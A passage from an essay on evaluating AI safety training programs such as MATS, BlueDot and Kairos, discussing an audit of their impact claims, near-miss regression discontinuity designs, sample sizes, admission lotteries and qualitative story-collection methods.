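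The test matters most for jobs that attract many good applicants. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, a story about a new junior researcher is weaker evidence than a similar story about someone who can run an organization. The only organization Thomas-Walters found that came close to answering the question about replacement was 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. It reported 15 cases of finding someone a job with an employer who wasn't otherwise considering them. This makes it more likely that the program affected who got the job, but the employer might still have found someone just as good.

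Founders are different because they create jobs. Hobbhahn didn't take his job at Apollo from another candidate, so MATS has good reason to emphasize stories like his. But Apollo needed starting capital and staff, and both might have gone to another safety organization. To find out what the field gained, one would have to compare Apollo with what those donors and researchers would have done instead.

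Programs can also help employers without changing who ends up in the field. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 got offers. An employer who recruits from those 120 can skip much of the work of finding good candidates, so the selection effect is partly a benefit, even if the program teaches participants nothing. Thomas-Walters accepts this point and suggests asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. But if screening is most of the benefit, a program should also have to show that it needs a three-month fellowship, since a good test might screen people more cheaply.

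## What would better evidence look like, and can programs collect it?

An evaluator needs a *comparison group* of similar people who did not take part in a program to tell whether it changed participants' careers or only picked people who would have done well anyway. In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters looked for comparison groups in the published results of 17 AI safety training programs and found none. Every program that discussed its counterfactual impact relied on self-report.

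Thomas-Walters used AI to search for and extract the programs' claims, then checked each figure against the live page. Those checks would catch a wrong figure, but not a study the search had missed. Still, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit at length and did not point to any such study.

None of the 17 programs had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began, so each could have picked the most flattering measure afterwards. One published a full cost per outcome. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and two put caveats beside their headline figures.

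Kairos appears on the list four times, once under its own name and once for each of three programs it runs (SPAR, Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project). The audit therefore covers 14 separate organizations, which makes the zeros slightly less striking.

Thomas-Walters also noticed that some of the highest success rates appear only in documents written to persuade. LASR Labs, a research program that takes 12 to 16 people at a time, claims in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship reports 70% in a donation appeal. Talos does give the numbers behind its figure, 58 out of 83 alumni, so readers can see how many people it covers.

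### Do richer programs share less?

Thomas-Walters thought the programs with the most money gave the fewest details. Her main example was BlueDot Impact's claim that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles". BlueDot still makes this claim on its home page without explaining it. The audit put BlueDot's funding at $35 million, about half of what BlueDot now reports.

BlueDot has been more open than this. It published its count of the 2022 cohort, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, in 2024, the same year it raised $5 million.

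Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp, Thomas-Walters's example of a poor but open program, had commissioned the Arb assessment because its fundraising was going badly. Better-funded programs had less reason to pay for one. This explains the pattern but doesn't refute it. If Kidd is right, donors could get more evaluations by insisting on them. His stronger objection was that MATS has the most money of all these programs and tries to share a lot of data. Thomas-Walters herself called MATS one of the most transparent programs in the audit. With only 14 organizations, and the richest of them an exception, the link between money and secrecy is weak at best.

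### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

Every program in the audit rejects most of its applicants, and according to Thomas-Walters, they all score applications numerically and keep applicants' contact details. She proposes using *near-miss applicants*, people who scored just below the admission cutoff, as the comparison group. A slightly more generous reader would have admitted some of them, so they should closely resemble the people who were barely admitted.

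Suppose Harbor, the made-up program, scored its 2,000 applicants out of 100 and admitted everyone with 70 or more. An evaluator would take the scores from a past round and look up people on both sides of 70 on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so no survey would be needed. The main outcome would be whether each person was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and publications would be a secondary outcome.

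The evaluator would then plot the outcome against the score and look for a jump at 70, a method called *regression discontinuity design*. If 35% of applicants just below the cutoff work in AI safety and 50% of those just above it do, Harbor raised the chance that applicants near the cutoff would work in the field by about 15 percentage points. Comparing all applicants might show that 60% of those admitted and 10% of those rejected work in AI safety, but much of that gap could be a selection effect.

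In support, Thomas-Walters cites the senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average score barely changed between the first rating and a later one, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. A half-point difference between two applicants may therefore mean very little. But these were one person's ratings in hindsight, and an admissions panel might do better or worse.

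The design has worked elsewhere. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs in the Netherlands who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the near-misses, a gap of about €180,000. The study found no sign that the gap came from work the first grant had made possible.

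Part of the gap arose because the near-misses applied for fewer grants afterwards. Rejection from an AI safety program could discourage people in the same way. If someone gave up on the field because MATS rejected them, their absence would be counted in a near-miss study as a benefit of MATS, even though they wouldn't have been rejected if MATS didn't exist.

Rejected applicants may also join another program, or get into the same one on a second try. An evaluator should keep them in the comparison group anyway, because removing the persistent ones would leave only the people who gave up. The study then measures what an offer adds beyond what applicants would have done without it, including other fellowships. A funder of a single program needs to know this, but the result could make fellowships as a whole look less useful than they are.

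MATS may have no single score that decides who gets in, since Kidd says that mentors choose the fellows and staff only help. An evaluator might compare the last applicant each mentor accepted with the next one on that mentor's list, if mentors kept such lists. The design only needs applicants just above and just below the cutoff to be alike, which can be true even if the cutoff isn't arbitrary. The commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps, objected that some programs admit whoever passes a fixed standard, but expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates. The design would fail if staff nudged applicants they liked over the cutoff.

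Programs also collected these scores for admissions decisions, not to study careers. Thomas-Walters says programs would need new consent from past applicants or a documented legal justification, and suggests adding a consent checkbox to future application forms.

### How many people would it take?

The harder problem is sample size. The table shows the smallest difference in success rates that a simple comparison of two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, if about half the people succeed.

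| People in each group | Smallest detectable gap | A program of about this size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 51 percentage points | LASR Labs, one cohort |
| 30 | 36 points | ARENA, one cohort |
| 100 | 20 points | MATS, one recent cohort |
| 400 | 10 points | SPAR, most of one round |
| 1,000 | 6 points | Several programs pooled |

With 15 people in each group, a program would have to raise its participants' success rate from about 25% to 76% for the study to detect the effect reliably. The table's figures are also optimistic, because only applicants near the cutoff are useful. A regression discontinuity design typically needs around three times as many people as a randomized comparison to detect the same gap, since it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a higher score.

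The effects programs have claimed are small by this standard. BlueDot's 2022 count implied that about six in every 100 people accepted would otherwise not be in the field, and detecting a gap of six points takes roughly 1,000 people in each group. BlueDot rejected only 108 of that year's 450 applicants. A check at 18 months would also count people who would have entered the field later without the program, so the measured gap might well be larger than six points, but one small cohort would still not be enough to detect it.

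Thomas-Walters accepts this and recommends pooling data from several programs, although the result would be less informative about any one of them. SPAR could perhaps collect enough data alone, since Kairos received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people.

A study too small to detect a worthwhile effect could do harm if people misread it. One commenter worried that such a study would find nothing and convince everyone that the programs don't work. Another pointed out that failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. To avoid this mistake, an evaluator can publish the range of effects that fit the data. With 15 people in each group, that range would usually include both no effect and a large one.

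### Admitting people by lottery

A commenter with experience in global health suggested that MATS get stronger evidence by randomizing one round of admissions among its best applicants. The applicants admitted and those turned away should then differ only by chance before the program began.

Kidd objected that MATS expects human-level AI within a few years, so "every MATS cohort counts", and that giving the best mentors slightly weaker fellows could waste the mentors' time. The mentors are also volunteers, and he thought top mentors would refuse to work with people they hadn't chosen. He also said that the most important results, such as new organizations and leading roles, appear 6 to 18 months after the program.

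These are decent reasons not to randomize a whole cohort, but they matter little for a study of past applicants. Thomas-Walters answered that her design wouldn't require any mentor to take an unwanted fellow or make any cohort worse. The delay isn't much of an obstacle either, because MATS already has several years of past fellows to study.

A smaller lottery would meet some of Kidd's concerns. Another commenter argued that if a program has *n* places, the ranking of its best 2*n* applicants is mostly noise, so drawing lots among them could be fair if the program explained the rules in advance. Applicants who lost the draw could get a certificate saying that they had reached the final group. The commenter from global health still felt it would be unfair for the best applicant to miss out by chance.

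MATS could make a lottery easier on mentors and applicants by admitting its clear favorites and drawing lots only for, say, the last 40 places among 80 close candidates. But comparing 40 people with 40 others can reliably detect only a gap of at least 31 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take ten such rounds, and Kidd doesn't think the field has that long to wait. A lottery large enough to give an answer sooner would take choices away from the mentors.

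Programs in other fields have run trials on people's education and careers. *Malengo Impact Model Update, Fall 2025* (Haushofer and Nerland, 2025) reports early results from a randomized trial of a charity that helps Ugandan high school graduates study in Germany. Participants earned $843 a month more in their first year, adjusted for purchasing power. However, moving to a richer country can raise someone's income almost at once, while founding a research organization takes longer and far fewer people do it.

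The global health commenter pointed out that MATS could study its past applicants privately and publish the analysis only if the result was flattering. A lottery announced in advance doesn't have this weakness. Thomas-Walters recommends that programs publish their definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data, and that whoever classifies the careers shouldn't know who was admitted. Many alumni list their fellowships on LinkedIn, but an assistant could remove those lines first.

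Neither design shows whether the employer would have found someone equally good, which is the other half of the placement test. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of hiring, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. The survey would be little more than one question, and managers could answer before their memories faded.

### Who should do the evaluating?

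Kidd says Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. He thinks they may be better than an independent analysis, because judging AI safety work requires technical and strategic knowledge that few evaluators have. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether training models on human feedback has made AI safer or more dangerous, so even a widely cited paper might have done harm.

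That is a good argument for involving experts, but not for keeping their conclusions private, because outsiders can't check an unpublished analysis and other programs can't learn from it. Another commenter replied that a grantmaker tries to pick the best grant available, which is different from measuring what a program changed. Kidd later agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be best. He said he would fund an AI safety counterpart to GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, if it weren't such an obvious conflict of interest.

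Unpublished evaluations can influence more than one donor. For *Improving Impact Infrastructure in the Talent Space*, Wasteson Wallén and Gruban (2025) interviewed seven funders about organizations that help people have more impact through their careers. Four said that recommendations and decisions by Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, significantly influenced their own. Three treated data on past impact as a key criterion, but none as the main one. They cared more about a project's strategy, its team and how much it could achieve if it went very well.

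Better evidence might not change funding much at first. One of the seven had delayed a decision for nearly ten months because they were uncertain about an organization's impact, but four of the five who weren't established in the area didn't see the missing data as a major gap. Wasteson Wallén and Gruban recommended starting with a few shared measures, such as the number of placements, and were unsure whether an independent evaluator would be worth the cost.

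Kairos published little evidence alongside a large grant. In 2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving, to be spent over two years, and mentioned a "shallow retrospective" of its programs. Kairos had an AI agent search for everyone in its historical program data, then checked by hand which of them worked full time at organizations it considered suitable. It found about 80 and called the estimate conservative, but did not say how many people it had searched for. Thomas-Walters wrongly described the 80 as the number of people Kairos had looked at.

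Kairos believes it is mainly responsible for a large share of these careers, partly because many of the 80 had attended no other organization's programs. This makes it less likely that several programs are claiming credit for the same person, but it doesn't show that the person would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Kairos could test that with fairly little effort by having its agent search for rejected applicants too. It is also building a database of program participants and job applicants, which it hopes will one day help track the impact of training programs. People will be able to opt out, so an evaluator would need to know whether successful people were less likely to do so.

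ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. According to ML4Good, the assessment gives a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats beside the headline figure, and it tries to estimate results for people who didn't answer. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps ran. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

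ML4Good is well placed to compare its participants with applicants it rejected after an interview. It has run about 12 bootcamps a year, typically interviewing around 40 people for each and admitting about 20. A year of bootcamps would give about 240 people in each group, enough to detect a gap of about 13 percentage points in a simple comparison. Not all the rejected applicants would be near-misses, so the evaluator would still have to adjust for their scores.

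### Collecting stories systematically

Even a good comparison shows only how much a program helped. Stories can show how it helped, and evaluators in other fields have developed ways to collect them without simply picking the best ones.

Robert Brinkerhoff developed the Success Case Method to evaluate workplace training. The evaluator sends a short survey to everyone who took part and uses it to find the people who gained most and least. The evaluator then interviews several people from each group, looks for documents or colleagues to confirm their accounts, and asks what made the difference. An AI safety program would need a good response rate, because the people who gained least may be the ones who don't reply. It would also have to publish the failures, which could reveal, for example, that fellows with absent mentors rarely finished their projects.

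Rick Davies devised the Most Significant Change method in the 1990s for a rural development program in Bangladesh. Staff regularly ask participants what the most important change in their lives has been and why it matters. Panels then discuss the stories, choose the most significant and record their reasons. To use the method, a program must collect stories repeatedly, give a panel time to debate them, and be willing to publish the panel's reasoning. The method deliberately favors unusual cases, so it can't show how often a program succeeds. But it might suit programs that believe a few alumni matter most, because they would have to explain why they chose each story.

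Both methods depend on what participants believe about causes. In a reply to Wasteson Wallén and Gruban, James Herbert proposed interviewing a sample of members of EA Netherlands, a community group, about how they became more capable or better connected, then checking whether they mention the group's programs. This avoids leading people toward a flattering answer. If someone describes three years of career changes and never mentions a program, that program probably wasn't decisive.

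A program with no money for any of this can still say how it chose its stories and from how many people. Harbor could write: "We drew four of our 200 alumni at random and also chose the two we consider most successful. One of the four declined. We have labeled each story as randomly drawn or chosen." Some of the people it drew would have left the field or found the program disappointing. Harbor should let them remain anonymous, since few people want to be named in a fundraising appeal as someone whose career failed.

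Each story should also name the other programs, grants and people that helped. The simplest way to learn about them is to ask alumni for their main influences before asking about the program. MATS's account of Apollo Research would then include Marius Hobbhahn's personal grants and Apollo's starting capital, so a donor could see what else the outcome depended on.
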